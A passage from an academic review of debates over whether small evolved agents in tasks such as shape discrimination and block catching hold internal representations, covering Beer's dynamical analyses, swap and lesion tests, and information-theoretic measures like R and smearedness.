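He found nothing in the network that fits this description. It had no circle or corner detectors, no combination of interneurons that seemed to stand for width, and no obvious counterpart to the decision. The same interneurons were active several times in a trial, with both shapes and in different circumstances. He thinks any meaning their activity has lies in how it shapes the agent's movement and sensitivity to what comes next.

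He argues more generally that internal states can do what people usually invoke representations to explain. An agent with internal states can respond to the same input in different ways depending on its past, carry out a sequence of actions without a trigger for each one, and prepare for what is about to happen. But physical systems in general have internal states, so if having them were enough for representation, the theory that minds work by manipulating representations would be untestable.

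Beer treats errors in a similar way. When the agent avoids a circle, he thinks it has lost its coordination with the object, as a juggler does after a mistimed throw. If disturbing a unit leads to an error, he takes this to show only that the unit has a role in the dynamics.

The argument about internal states is convincing against anyone who uses the word that loosely, but the two-part test requires more than an internal state. The argument about errors works against arbitrary disturbances but is less convincing against a swap, where the experimenter predicts what the agent will do. If giving a unit its value for a diamond made the agent treat a circle as a diamond, the unit would have a dynamical role. But that role would depend on which shape the value normally goes with, and Beer's description would leave that out.

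### Fitzpatrick's search for detectors

Beer had published the basic design in 1996 and asked whether agents of this kind contain circle and diamond detectors. Fitzpatrick tried to answer this in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper for a course at MIT, by evolving and analyzing his own agent. The agent had the same arrangement of seven sensory units, five interneurons and two motor units, and it also relied on width. It treated a circle 42.4 units across as a diamond and a diamond shrunk to 30 units as a circle.

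Switching the shape in mid-fall gave a simpler result than it did in Beer's agent. A new shape introduced early enough changed the outcome, but one introduced later did not, even when the object was in full view. So the task does not force every agent to make and unmake a decision repeatedly.

Fitzpatrick then tested which sensors mattered. Blinding a sensor also disrupted the agent's approach to the object, which made the results hard to interpret. He instead applied a swap test, feeding one sensor the readings it would have had for the opposite shape and leaving the other six unchanged. Only two of the seven sensors had a large effect. When the object started on the right, these were the rightmost sensor and the one just left of centre. Their activity overlapped in time for a diamond, but for a circle there was a gap after one stopped and before the other started. By artificially varying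 the length of this gap, he could produce anything from full approach to full retreat.

The interneurons were harder to interpret. All five correlated with the object's width, as one might expect because every sensor feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another, so looking for correlations ruled out none of them. He therefore gave each interneuron a brief push, or "kick", at different times while a diamond was falling. Only kicks to unit 2 or unit 5 had much effect, and only between about steps 50 and 100, when they could make the agent catch the diamond.

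Fitzpatrick accepts that this looks something like representation, since the state of the two units at that point correlates with the object and determines what the agent does. He prefers to call it a bifurcation, a point where a small difference sends a system down one of two paths. The same units have a different interpretation before and after the critical period, if they have one at all. The timing changes with the distance to the object, and when the object is on the left, units 1 and 4 take over from 2 and 5. He also thinks a representation needs a user, and he could not identify one inside the agent.

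The change of units is weak evidence for his view. He had required the network to be symmetrical, and units 4 and 1 mirror units 2 and 5, so 4 and 1 had to take over when the object was on the other side. A short critical period also seems compatible with representation, because a unit could briefly hold information about width and do something else the rest of the time.

The more serious difficulty is that a hard enough kick at a sensitive moment may tip the agent into the other behaviour, whatever the unit normally tracks. Fitzpatrick noticed only slight differences between circles and diamonds in the early activity of unit 2. To find out whether these differences matter, an experimenter would need to record unit 2's value in a circle trial at, say, step 70 and write it into a matching diamond trial. If the natural difference were too small to change the outcome, the kick would have shown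 only that the behaviour is sensitive to large changes in unit 2. The difference might also work only in combination with similar differences in other units, and the experimenter would then have to swap the values of all those units together.

In a footnote, Mirolli mentions another agent he evolved, in which one unit went high for diamonds and low for circles. He did not think this settled the matter, rightly noting that an observer may be able to read the unit even if the agent doesn't use it. Swapping the unit's high and low values would have tested whether the agent did. This agent also shows that a unit resembling a diamond detector can evolve in a network of this design, so the lack of one in the two agents he and Beer analyzed can't be a general fact about such networks.

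### Could the analysis have found a representation?

The journal that published the 2003 analysis also published commentaries on it, including Bullock's *Making Room for Representation* (2003). Bullock asked whether a dynamical analysis would reveal a representation if there were one. If the method can't detect representations, it will produce an explanation without them even for a conventional computer program that plainly manipulates symbols, and its failure to find any in Beer's agent would be unsurprising.

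He also objected to the idea that internal states should match our own description of the task fairly directly. They might instead correspond to something that matters to the agent's mechanism but is missing from our description, such as the difference between two sensors' activity. That difference controlled what Fitzpatrick's agent did, but nobody who described the task as telling circles from diamonds would have thought to look for it.

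A positive control would answer part of Bullock's worry. Someone could apply the same dynamical analysis to an agent known to store and use a cue, such as the four-unit agent, and see whether unit A stands out. Without one, it is hard to know how much weight to give Beer's report that he found no evidence of a representation.

In another commentary, *Mind/body problems?*, de Pinedo and Noble instead agree with Beer that the agent has no representations, and urge him to go further and give up the idea that cognition happens inside the head. They think knowledge and meaning belong to the agent and its environment together, so one can keep these concepts without looking for them in the network. They also insist on keeping descriptions of the whole agent, such as "circle catcher". They argue that it would be very difficult and perhaps impossible to see from the equations alone that the complexity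 they describe served to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

The two-part test also depends on that level of description, because an experimenter has to know what the agent was selected to do to judge whether its behaviour after a swap suits the other shape. But this does not rule out representation inside the agent. For any agent, however much its body and environment contribute to its behaviour, it remains an open question whether a particular unit's value makes a difference because of what it tracks.

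Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, doubts that an explanation can treat neural, bodily and environmental factors alike. He imagines a child playing the circles-and-diamonds task as a video game. She might make a move and know at once that it was a mistake, but be unable to correct it in time. Beer's agent can't have this mismatch between knowledge and action, because it has a single network that produces its movements and nothing that could count as a separate judgement.

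Clark thinks this is also why the results on commitment look odd. Beer counts a decision as made only when the agent can no longer change course. But people often make firm decisions and later change them, sometimes without new information, and we don't usually say that the earlier decision never happened. If judgement can differ from behaviour, an agent can also misrepresent something in a sense that goes beyond failing to respond well. Clark suspects that an agent that really knew the difference between the shapes would have inner states that code for them. He admits that he may seem to be unfairly changing the standard.

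He probably asks for more than testing a unit requires. The four-unit agent can't recognize its own mistakes, but unit A can still be right while a motor fails, or wrong while the motors work perfectly, so we can separate misrepresentation from other causes of failure. Nobody has identified a state in Beer's agent that could be right or wrong independently of where the agent ends up, so he can describe all its errors as losses of coordination.

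### Different senses of the word

Some of these disagreements may be about the word "representation" rather than the agents. Inman Harvey argues in *Misrepresentations* that people in such disputes use the word in various, often incompatible, senses, and that much confusion would disappear if they recognized this. He thinks that interesting problems would remain, and that artificial life, the field that builds and evolves simulated creatures, is well suited to studying them.

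The debate over Beer's agent involves different definitions of representation. Beer requires a state with an intelligible meaning that stands in for something, and Fitzpatrick also requires something that uses the state. Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, argues that traditional cognitive science uses the term more specifically, for an internal model that can guide behaviour when the senses give too little information. On that reading, a state that merely varies with something outside the agent is not a representation.

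His example of such a model is a robot built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins that moves on a table and sounds an alarm when it reaches the edge. It has no edge sensors. Underneath, it carries a piece of sandpaper shaped like the table. As the robot moves, two small wheels move the paper so that their position on it always matches the robot's position on the table. When a wheel meets a ridge at the end of the paper, the alarm rings.

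This robot would also pass the two-part test. The position of the paper tracks the robot's location, and if someone shifted the paper by hand, the alarm should ring in the wrong place. Beer's agent has no comparable part, so it clearly fails Keijzer's standard. Whether it passes the two-part test is unknown, because nobody has reported the necessary swaps on it. Someone could accept both verdicts without contradiction, because the two standards test for different things.

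### Mirolli's two tasks

In work with evolved agents, the most influential sense of "representation" is standing in for something. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* sets out the philosopher John Haugeland's 1991 definition as three conditions. The system must coordinate its behaviour with something that is not reliably present, it must do so by having something else stand in for that thing, and the stand-in must belong to a general representational scheme. Facchin points out that the last condition makes the definition circular, since it uses representation to explain representation. These debates rely mainly on the first two conditions.

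An agent that can always see the object has little need to represent it internally. Beer granted some truth to the criticism that his task was not "representation-hungry" enough. The term comes from a 1994 paper by Clark and Josefa Toribio. Beer replied that even in his task the object alone does not determine the agent's behaviour, because the agent's changing internal state affects how it responds. But he agreed that researchers should go on to study tasks that require short-term memory and selective attention.

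Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, adopted Beer's method of building minimal agents and asking whether their internal states involve representations. He turned "standing in" into a testable criterion and applied it to agents that perform simple categorization tasks. In his first experiment he found no representation, but agents with no internal states could also perform the same task well. After he made a simple change that gave the agents more need for a stand-in, their internal states met the criterion.

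The success of agents without internal states greatly weakens the first result. If an agent can do a task by reacting to its present inputs, we should not expect to find a stand-in, and not finding one tells us little about agents in general. Beer's own agent performed much worse when he reduced the lag in its interneurons, so it does depend on internal states that carry over from one moment to the next, even though the task can be solved without them.

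Mirolli's second result partly answers Bullock's question. With the same criterion, the result was negative on one task and positive on another, so agents of this kind can satisfy it. The second result challenges the broader suggestion that we have no further use for the idea of representation once we understand an agent as a dynamical system. It doesn't challenge Beer's conclusion about his own agent, which is consistent with the first experiment. Mirolli argues for reconciling the dynamical view with the idea of representation.

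### From needing memory to having a representation

Clark and Toribio call a task representation-hungry if what matters is either absent, so that it sends the agent no usable signal, or abstract, so that its signals are too varied or unruly to rely on directly. One of their examples is macaques that see another monkey grooming a high-ranking female and later avoid fights with the groomer, because the female is likely to side with it. The grooming is over by then, so it seems that the macaques must have stored what they saw. Facchin reads Clark and Toribio as pointing out that opponents of representation had explained only the easier cases, not as claiming that any agent that succeeds on a representation-hungry task must have a representation.

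Facchin objects that even this weaker argument relies on an unstated assumption that if the thing itself gives the agent no information, the rest of the environment doesn't either. His counterexample is Benedetta, who lands at an airport about 60 kilometres from Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She has never been to the city and has no mental map of it. She can't see the cathedral, but she gets there using station signs, metro maps and perhaps her phone.

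Facchin claims only that the information was available to Benedetta from outside, so its absence from the cathedral itself gives us no reason to assume that she stored it internally. One could object that she must represent something to understand the signs. Facchin replies that this changes the subject, because he is explicitly not trying to show that her head contains no representations.

Simulated agents can do this too. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent without a memory in a maze, and it kept track of a cue by walking along the wall on the correct side. It would have been wrong to infer from the demands of the task that the network contained a memory. But an experimenter can check every input that a simulated agent receives after the cue has gone, which nobody could do for a traveller in Milan. If none of those inputs carries information about the cue and the agent still succeeds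 reliably, something inside it must have stored the cue.

That would show that the agent has memory, but not which units hold the information or what the stored state does. Beer's point about internal states still applies to these questions, and we can make progress on them only by intervening on the state.

Sangati and Hofmann (2020), in *The Role of Co-Representations in Joint Tracking*, started from a task that psychologists had designed for pairs of people. A target moves back and forth between two borders, and the partners have to keep a tracker on top of it, but one can accelerate the tracker only to the left and the other only to the right. To do well, they have to start slowing the tracker before the target turns round. Many psychologists took this to require "co-representation", in which each partner internally predicts what the other will do.

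Sangati and Hofmann evolved pairs of agents, each with a network of eight units, to do a version of this task. They chose to study pairs in which both agents varied their output, and the best of these achieved a fitness of 0.966 out of 1. At the right-hand border, this pair turned the tracker back before the target arrived, as people do, but at the left-hand border it seemed to react afterwards. The researchers had not built in any mechanism for representing a partner. They recognised that the pair's success, by itself, could mean either that the task does not require co-representation or that these simple agents are capable of it.

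They defined a co-representation as an internal state of one agent that correlates with the other's future action and contributes to their joint performance. They tested for the correlation with transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's past helps to predict another variable's future. They examined units 5 to 8 in each agent and controlled for the positions of the target and tracker, which could otherwise produce a link by themselves. Near the middle of the track, they found no link between either agent's units and the other's motor output. Shortly before the target reached a border, where anticipating a partner would be most useful, all four units in the left agent helped to predict the right agent's output, and one unit in the right agent helped to predict the left agent's.

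Sangati and Hofmann acknowledge that they did not test the second half of their definition. Another of their experiments shows that the agents don't need live interaction, but it doesn't rule out that they predict their partner. They replaced one partner with a recording of its output from an earlier run of the same trial, and the tracker moved almost exactly as before. They conclude that the agents are not sensitive to a live partner and simply rely on its usual contribution. But the recording contained the same actions at the same times, so any prediction an agent made about its partner would still have been correct. To test prediction, an experimenter would have to leave the partner alone and set the agent's own units to the values they have shortly before the partner acts differently. If those units anticipate the partner, the agent should adjust its output to an action that never comes.

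## Block-catching agents: information beyond the sensors

Sangati and Hofmann asked the yes-or-no question of whether a unit helped to predict a partner's next action. Measuring how much information a unit carries also requires deciding how much is enough. Avraham, Chechik and Ruppin (2003) faced this problem in *Are there representations in embodied evolved agents?*, which they present as the first rigorously quantitative study of the subject. They developed two measures of representation based on information theory and applied them to agents that had evolved to categorize what they saw by a generalized XOR rule. XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, knowing one gives 0 bits of information about the answer, while knowing both gives 1 bit.

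The measures did not settle whether the agents had representations. Avraham and colleagues still had to choose an arbitrary threshold, which left them much freedom to answer yes or no. They thought the measures were more useful for finding patterns of activity that distinguish one category from another.

A better threshold would not have helped with the four-unit agent, because any threshold classifies A, B and D the same way. The loss of fitness in a swap test is also a matter of degree, but a small loss clearly means that the agent gains little from having the unit match the feature.

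### R, and why a camera scores zero

Lars Marstaller, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami asked a question that needs no threshold: does the information in an agent's internal states increase as evolution improves the agent? In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, they started from Haugeland's idea of a stand-in. Their measure, $R$, is the mutual information between the environment and the whole set of internal states, corrected as before for the current sensor readings:

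$$R = I(E;M \mid S) = H(M \mid S) - H(M \mid E, S)$$

where $E$ is the state of the environment, $M$ the internal states and $S$ now the current readings of the sensors.

Marstaller and colleagues explain the correction with a digital camera. The camera's internal states match the scene very closely, so $I(E;M)$ is high. But the input to the photo chip, $S$, completely determines those states, so $H(M \mid S) = 0$. The term subtracted from it must also be 0, so the camera has an $R$ of 0.

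This works for the chip but not for the memory card. Suppose the camera took a picture a minute ago and someone has since put the lens cap on. The sensor now reads black, so its reading no longer determines what the camera holds. If the scene varies between occasions but rarely changes within a minute, the stored picture carries information about it that the sensor lacks, and $R$ is positive. The researchers give a second reason for excluding the camera: its pictures do not affect what it does next and serve no goal of its own. That reason would also exclude the memory card, but nothing in the formula corresponds to it.

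Taking the sensors into account can also increase the information. Suppose a unit is 1 when either the block is large or the sensor is on, but not both. If size and sensor are independent and evenly split, the unit alone carries 0 bits about size. Together with the sensor reading, it determines the size exactly, so its $R$ is 1 bit. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, note that the information shared by world, brain and sensors, which one subtracts from $I(E;M)$ to get $R$, is mostly negative. When it is negative, $R$ is larger than the ordinary mutual information. That seems right for an agent that uses its memory to interpret what it sees, but it means that a unit with a high $R$ may be of no use on its own.

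### A task that needs memory

Marstaller and colleagues modified Beer's task so that the agent could not solve it by reacting to its present inputs alone. The world is a grid 20 units wide and 20 high, and its left and right edges join. A block falls from the top in 20 steps, moving one unit sideways at each step, always in the same direction. The agent should catch blocks that are two units wide and avoid blocks that are four units wide. It catches a block if any part of the block overlaps it at the last step. Every agent faces all 80 combinations of 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions.

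The agent moves along the bottom row, at most one unit per step. It can keep pace with a block but can't gain on one that is moving away, so it helps to know the block's direction early. The agent has four sensors that point straight up, with a blind spot two units wide in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns reveal the size of the block. When a small block is directly above the blind spot, the sensors read the same as if there were no block. According to the researchers, an agent can succeed only by comparing readings from at least two moments.

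With 80 trials of 20 steps each, the world can be in 1,600 states. The researchers reduced these to four yes-or-no features, and they admit the choice reflects their own view of what matters in the task.

| Feature | Value 0 | Value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Block sensed | no sensor is on | at least one sensor is on |
| Side | block is to the agent's left | block is to its right |
| Size | two units | four units |
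| Direction | moving left | moving right |

They could then measure how much a single node carries about a single feature. The agent runs through its trials while the computer records the node, the feature and the sensors at every step. The frequency of each combination serves as its probability. For node $j$ and feature $i$,

$$R_{ij} = I(E_i; M_j \mid S) = \sum_s p(s)\, I(E_i; M_j \mid S = s)$$

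which is the information the node carries under each sensor pattern $s$, averaged over the patterns. To take invented numbers, suppose that all the sensors are off in half of the steps, and that in those steps the two sizes are equally common and a node matches the size nine times in ten. The node then carries 0.531 bits in those steps. If it carries nothing under the other sensor patterns, its $R$ for size is half of that, or about 0.27 bits.

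The feature "block sensed" fits this definition badly. The current sensor readings determine whether any sensor is on, so a node can add no information about this beyond those readings. $R$ for this feature must therefore be 0 if the feature and the sensor readings come from the same moment. Hintze and colleagues later used only the other three features.

### What happened over 10,000 generations

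The researchers evolved two types of network, each with 4 sensor nodes, 10 hidden nodes and 2 motor nodes. One was a Markov brain with deterministic gates. The other was an artificial neural network whose nodes sum their weighted inputs and pass the result through a smooth curve. Its wiring could evolve as well as its weights, because in an earlier experiment networks with fixed wiring had improved while their $R$ stayed about the same. To select parents, the algorithm multiplied an agent's score by 1.1 for each block it handled correctly and divided it by 1.1 for each mistake, so correcting one mistake raised the score by 21%.

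Before running evolution, the researchers generated 100,000 random networks of each type. The two types had similar distributions of fitness and of $R$, so neither had an initial advantage. They then ran evolution 200 times for each type, with 100 agents per population and 10,000 generations per run.

Fitness and $R$ both rose along the line of descent, and the Markov brains ended higher on both than the neural networks. In 18 of the 200 runs, a Markov brain evolved that handled all 80 blocks correctly. The best neural network handled 77, and on average the neural networks were still improving when the runs ended. Across the 200 final Markov brains, fitness and $R$ had a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would be an exact match between the rankings), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

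Marstaller and colleagues suspect that storing facts about the world is harder for neural networks because each node can only add and squash its inputs, while a gate in a Markov brain can compute any logical function. They too quickly dismiss a simpler possibility, that some of the difference in $R$ between the two types, and perhaps the missing correlation, comes from how they converted the networks' node values to calculate $R$. The hidden nodes take values between −1 and 1, and the researchers turned every value below 0 into 0 and every other value into 1. A node that was at 0.2 for small blocks and 0.8 for large ones would distinguish the sizes perfectly, but after conversion it would always be 1 and have an $R$ of 0. They argue that binning values does not bias $R$, but the mathematics behind the argument guarantees this only as the bins become very small. With two bins per node, the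 conversion can lose information about the environment but can't add any.

The neural networks' result also limits the claim that $R$ should predict an agent's success in any cognitive system. An agent that handles 77 of 80 blocks in a task that requires memory must be storing something. If its $R$ does not predict how well it does compared with others of its type, then either $R$ does not measure everything these agents store, or the differences in their performance do not come from how much they store.

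### Which nodes hold which features

The researchers diagrammed every connection in one of the perfect Markov brains. Four of its ten hidden nodes did nothing. The other six received signals from the sensors, from one another and in some cases from the motor nodes, which lets the network register its own movement and use the motors as extra memory. The researchers wrote the behaviour of the eight working nodes (those six and the two motors) as rules using AND, OR and NOT. The rules describe the network exactly but don't make it obvious how it catches small blocks. The researchers call such designs "epistemically opaque".

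$R$ is easier to interpret. When the researchers calculated it for each of the six hidden nodes and each feature, they found that some nodes carried information mainly about one feature, while others carried information about several. These amounts changed over the generations. The researchers also note that a pair of nodes can carry more information than the two carry separately, as in the XOR example, so a table of single nodes may be incomplete. They did not search the combinations, although six nodes have only 63 combinations per feature, so the search would have been manageable.

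They also asked whether the network's state reflects the world as it is now or as it was a moment ago. They compared $M$ at the present step with $E$ at the same step and at up to three steps earlier, taking the current sensors into account. In both types of network, $R$ increased from the present step to two steps back, then fell at three. They conclude that evolution produces the capacity to represent the environment, while the representations themselves form during an agent's life, as it gathers information from watching a block.

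That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison of time steps supports it less than it seems to. A block's size and direction never change during a trial, so any difference between $R$ for the past and $R$ for the present must come from the other two features, the side and whether the agent sensed the block. The current sensors determine whether the agent senses a block now, but not whether it sensed one two steps ago, so that feature can add to $R$ for the past but not to $R$ for the present. Delay might explain the rest of the difference. If a signal takes two steps to pass from the sensors through the hidden nodes, the network's state will match the recent past whether or not the agent is gathering evidence. Plotting $R$ for size alone against the number of steps since the agent first sensed the block would show whether a representation of size forms during a trial.

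### Does the agent use what R measures?

A unit that copies the cue but affects nothing, like B in the four-unit agent, has the same $R$ as unit A. Marstaller and colleagues recognize that not every internal state is a representation, and they offer two kinds of evidence that the states they measured guide the agent.

One comes from predictive information, $I(S_t; A_{t+1})$, which is how much the sensor readings at one step tell us about the motor outputs $A$ at the next. It was high early in the evolution of the Markov brains and then fell. The total entropy of the motor outputs stayed fairly constant, so the part that the sensors did not predict grew:

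$$H_{\text{unpred}} = H(A_{t+1}) - I(S_t; A_{t+1}) = H(A_{t+1} \mid S_t)$$

In the neural networks, predictive information rose slightly overall, and the unpredicted part grew less than it did in the Markov brains.

For the Markov brains this is good evidence that internal states came to matter more. Their gates are deterministic, so any part of the next movement that the sensors don't determine must depend on the other nodes. But it could depend on nodes that carry no information about the block. For example, an agent might have an internal clock that makes it step left and right in turn. Its sensors would not predict its movements, so $H_{\text{unpred}}$ would be high. If it also had a node that copied the block's direction but had no effect on its movements, $R$ would be high too. An experimenter with only these two numbers would think that the agent was steering by a memory of the direction.

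Their other evidence is that, in the Markov brains, $R$ and fitness rose together over the generations and were correlated across runs. There would be less reason to expect this if the information were useless. But higher fitness could be at least part of the cause of higher $R$. A good agent positions itself so that it sees the block clearly and for longer, which by itself would increase the information that reaches its nodes, including nodes that have no effect. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), two of whom also worked on the earlier study, say in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* that $R$ need not be correlated with fitness, because an agent might represent an approaching threat and fail to respond, or do well by relying on its sensors alone.

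Another problem with $R$ is that it can be positive for a purely reactive agent, because Marstaller and colleagues include the two motor nodes among the internal states. Suppose an agent with no hidden nodes steps right whenever a sensor on its right is on. By the time the motor node has its new value, the agent and the block may have moved and the sensor readings may have changed. The motor node still reflects the earlier reading, so it carries information about the block that the current sensors lack. This makes $R$ positive if the experimenter pairs the motor node's value with the newer reading.

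The agent's movements also help determine one of the features, which side the block is on. The side is defined relative to the agent, so an agent that escapes to the right of a large block leaves the block on its left. Its motor nodes will then be correlated with the block's side because the agent's movement changed that side. Leaving the motor nodes out of $M$ would help, but hidden nodes can receive input from the motor nodes and pick up the same correlation.

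The shuffle and swap tests would be easy to run here, since the networks are deterministic and there are only 80 trials. For a node with a high $R$ for size, an experimenter could take two trials with the same start and direction, one with a small block and one with a large block, and copy the node's value from the large-block trial into the small-block trial. If the agent then avoided the small block, the node would pass the swap test. The researchers mention forcing single nodes to 0 or 1, but only to identify nodes that do nothing. They leave open what the other nodes contribute to particular actions, a question that later causal analyses of block-catching agents address.

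### Information spread over many nodes

Some nodes in the perfect Markov brain carried information about several features. Hintze and colleagues examined how common this is by comparing Markov brains with two kinds of neural network that have memory. A recurrent network feeds the values of ten nodes back in at the next step, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM) has more elaborate internal channels for keeping information. The world was now 16 units wide and 32 high, which gave 64 starting conditions.

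Agents with perfect scores evolved in 154 of 400 runs with Markov brains, 130 of 400 with recurrent networks and 64 of 400 with LSTMs. The task was not identical to the earlier one, but given how often recurrent networks reached a perfect score, it is hard to argue that neural networks in general are bad at storing the information needed to catch blocks.

For each perfect agent, the researchers calculated $R$ for every hidden node and each of three features (size, side and direction), leaving the motor nodes out. They then defined "smearedness", which measures overlap. Say a node carries 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about side and 0.3 about size. For each pair of features, one takes the smaller of the two amounts, which gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and adds them up to get 0.7. Doing this for every node gives the first formula. The second does the same for pairs of nodes that carry information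 about the same feature:

$$S_N = \sum_{\text{nodes } i}\;\sum_{j>k} \min(R_{ji}, R_{ki}), \qquad S_C = \sum_{\text{features } i}\;\sum_{j>k} \min(R_{ij}, R_{ik})$$

In both formulas, the first index of $R$ is the feature and the second is the node. $S_N$ is high if individual nodes carry several features, and $S_C$ is high if several nodes carry the same feature.

On both measures, Markov brains were the least smeared and recurrent networks the most, with LSTMs in between. In the Markov brains, a few nodes came to carry information about the block's direction early in evolution and kept doing so, whereas in the recurrent networks nearly all the nodes carried some of this information. Differences in wiring probably explain much of this. Each gate in a Markov brain connects only a few nodes, and a mutation to one gate has limited effects, while in the other two types nearly everything connects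 to everything else.

The researchers then added noise by giving each sensor a random reading with some probability at every step. Markov brains coped best and recurrent networks worst, and the researchers conclude that spreading information over many nodes makes a network more vulnerable to noise. The evidence is thin, because they fitted their line to only three points, the averages for the three types of agent. The types also differ in many other ways, such as whether their nodes take two values or a continuous range. A better comparison would be between agents of the same type that differ in how widely they spread information across their nodes.

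Smearedness is also better read as a measure of how much single nodes overlap in what they carry, whether or not the agent uses it, than as a measure of how widely information is spread. In the four-unit agent, A, B and D each carry 0.531 bits about the food's side, so the three pairs add up to an $S_C$ of about 1.59 bits, even though the agent relies on A alone. If two nodes revealed the size of the block only in combination, as in the XOR example, each would have an $R$ of 0 for size, so they would add nothing to smearedness even though the information was spread across both. The measure also doubles if every $R$ in the network doubles, so a network can get a higher score just by holding more information.

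### Selecting for R itself

In the experiments so far, the algorithm rewarded agents only for handling blocks correctly. Schossau and colleagues tried rewarding information as well. They returned to the version with 80 trials, in which most runs get stuck at around 80% of the maximum score, and chose parents by

$$\omega = 1.1^{\alpha}\left(\frac{R}{R_{\max}} + 1\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of blocks handled correctly and $R_{\max}$ is the highest value that $R$ could have in theory. Going from no $R$ to the maximum doubles the score, which is worth as much as about seven more correct blocks.

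Over 128 runs, agents selected in this way improved faster and reached a higher average score after 10,000 generations than agents selected for performance alone. Four of the seven other network properties that the researchers tried in place of $R$, such as genome size, also helped. They argue that selecting for $R$ helps because a useful capacity often takes several mutations to build. A mutation that lets a node store the block's direction brings no advantage until another mutation connects that node to the motors, and it may disappear by chance before then unless a bonus for $R$ keeps it in the population.

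This suggests that the kind of information $R$ measures can help agents evolve to catch blocks well. Rewarding $R$ also makes selection history a worse guide to what the nodes do. In ordinary runs, tracking direction gives a node an advantage only if it improves behaviour, but with a bonus for $R$, the node can spread just because it tracks direction, even if nothing reads it. If a thing's function is what selection favoured it for, such a node would have the function of carrying information but not of guiding the agent. Schossau and colleagues also selected agents for $R$ alone. $R$ rose, as they expected, and they acknowledge that an agent may form representations without using them to perform better. Such agents would provide good negative controls for the swap test, since they should contain many nodes that are rich in information but irrelevant to behaviour.

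### When parts and features don't match one to one

Searching for the node that represents size assumes that such a node exists. In *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation*, Arnold, Suzuki and Arita (2015) distinguish two ways the parts of a network can relate to features of its environment. In a one-to-one correspondence, each part deals with one feature, so we can say what each part is for. In a many-to-many correspondence, each part is involved with many features and each feature with many parts. They think that representation depends on fairly specific correspondence, and that evolved and trained networks usually have only the fuzzy kind. They ask what would make evolution favor the specific kind.

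Arnold and colleagues argue that rewarding correct behaviour is not enough to favour networks whose parts correspond to features of the environment, because many different networks can produce the same behaviour. In their example, a picture consists of three overlapping shapes, and an agent has to say whether each point is black or white. One agent builds its answers from four square tiles and another from the same three shapes as the picture. Both give the same answers, so selection for correct answers cannot favour either. But if one of the shapes moves, the second agent only has to move one part, while the first has to redraw its tiles. An agent that must keep adjusting to a changing environment therefore benefits from parts that correspond to the things that change. They conclude that selection for the ability to learn indirectly favours correspondence. They don't claim that learning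 requires it, and they accept that the disadvantages of such a design could sometimes outweigh the benefit.

The researchers tested this with agents that collect food. In one set of populations, they randomized which network output caused which movement, so every new agent had to learn to control its own body. These networks had additional neurons that changed the connections during the agent's life. In the comparison populations, the outputs always had the same effects and the connections stayed fixed. The learners evolved more compact networks, using only a few of the available neurons, and the results were more alike from run to run. Their neurons also specialized. For example, one neuron was positive when a step forward was a good move and negative when a left turn was. In the agents that did not learn, control was spread over the network.

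The two sets of populations differed both in whether they needed to learn and in whether they had the extra neurons for learning, so the neurons alone might explain some of the difference in results. A third set, with the extra neurons but no need to learn, would help separate the two effects. The specialized neuron also corresponds to a choice between two actions rather than to an object such as food, so someone looking for a neuron that tracks food might not recognize this as a kind of correspondence.

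Arnold and colleagues count any memory that affects behaviour, however brief, as learning. By that definition all the block-catchers learn, since they have to remember what they saw a few steps earlier. Yet the same task produced fairly specialized nodes in Markov brains and very little specialization in recurrent networks. The need to remember is evidently not enough to produce one-to-one correspondence when every node connects to every other.

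The two-part test can still be run when the correspondence is many-to-many, but the results are harder to interpret. If ten nodes each carry a little information about size, the experimenter may have to swap several together. At the extreme, swapping every internal node replaces the agent's entire internal state. If the agent then behaves as though the block were the other size, we learn that the state as a whole stores the size, which we may already have inferred from the agent's success while its sensors were ambiguous. The test is most informative when swapping a small group of nodes is enough to change the behavior.

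### In the units or in the agent's position

$R$ is based on the assumption that an agent's memory is entirely inside its network. In a 2015 paper, Beer and Paul Williams studied a task that gives reason to doubt this. Two objects of different sizes fall one after the other, and the agent has to catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The first object is gone when the second arrives, so comparing them requires some trace of the first object's size.

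They analyzed an evolved agent in two ways. They used information theory to follow how information about the two objects' sizes moved through the system and combined into a decision. They used dynamical systems theory to find where the network would settle, at each moment, if its current input stayed fixed. Early in the second object's fall, the network was heading towards a single state, whatever the sizes. Later there were two such states, and the network headed for one when the agent was going to catch the object and for the other when it was going to avoid it.

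Beer and Williams regard the two accounts as compatible. This is more conciliatory than Beer's conclusion about his 2003 agent, that talk of representation was of no use. The dynamical account explains how the network takes one path or the other, and the information-theoretic account identifies what the difference between the paths depends on. Neither account alone shows what would happen if a unit had the value that normally goes with a different first object.

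The task also doesn't dictate where the trace should be. Both "largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies" evolved, according to *information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, the abstract of a talk by Beer on this work, from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. An agent could keep the first object's size in its units while it waits. It could also use its position as the memory, like the maze agent without a memory that Déletang and colleagues trained. It would then see the second object from an angle that depended on the first object's size, so its sensors would carry information about the first object.

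An agent of the second kind could have a low $R$ even if its memory were excellent, because its sensors would already reveal the remembered size. A high $R$ also doesn't show that the agent keeps the information only in its units. An experimenter could test where the information is kept by intervening in the gap between the two objects. As in the maze, moving the agent would ruin its performance if it relied on position. Swapping in the unit values from a trial with a different first object would change its choice if it relied on the units. An agent that used both might fail only partly in each case, and the size of each loss would show how much it depended on its position or its units.

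## Foraging agents with a command neuron: what lesions show

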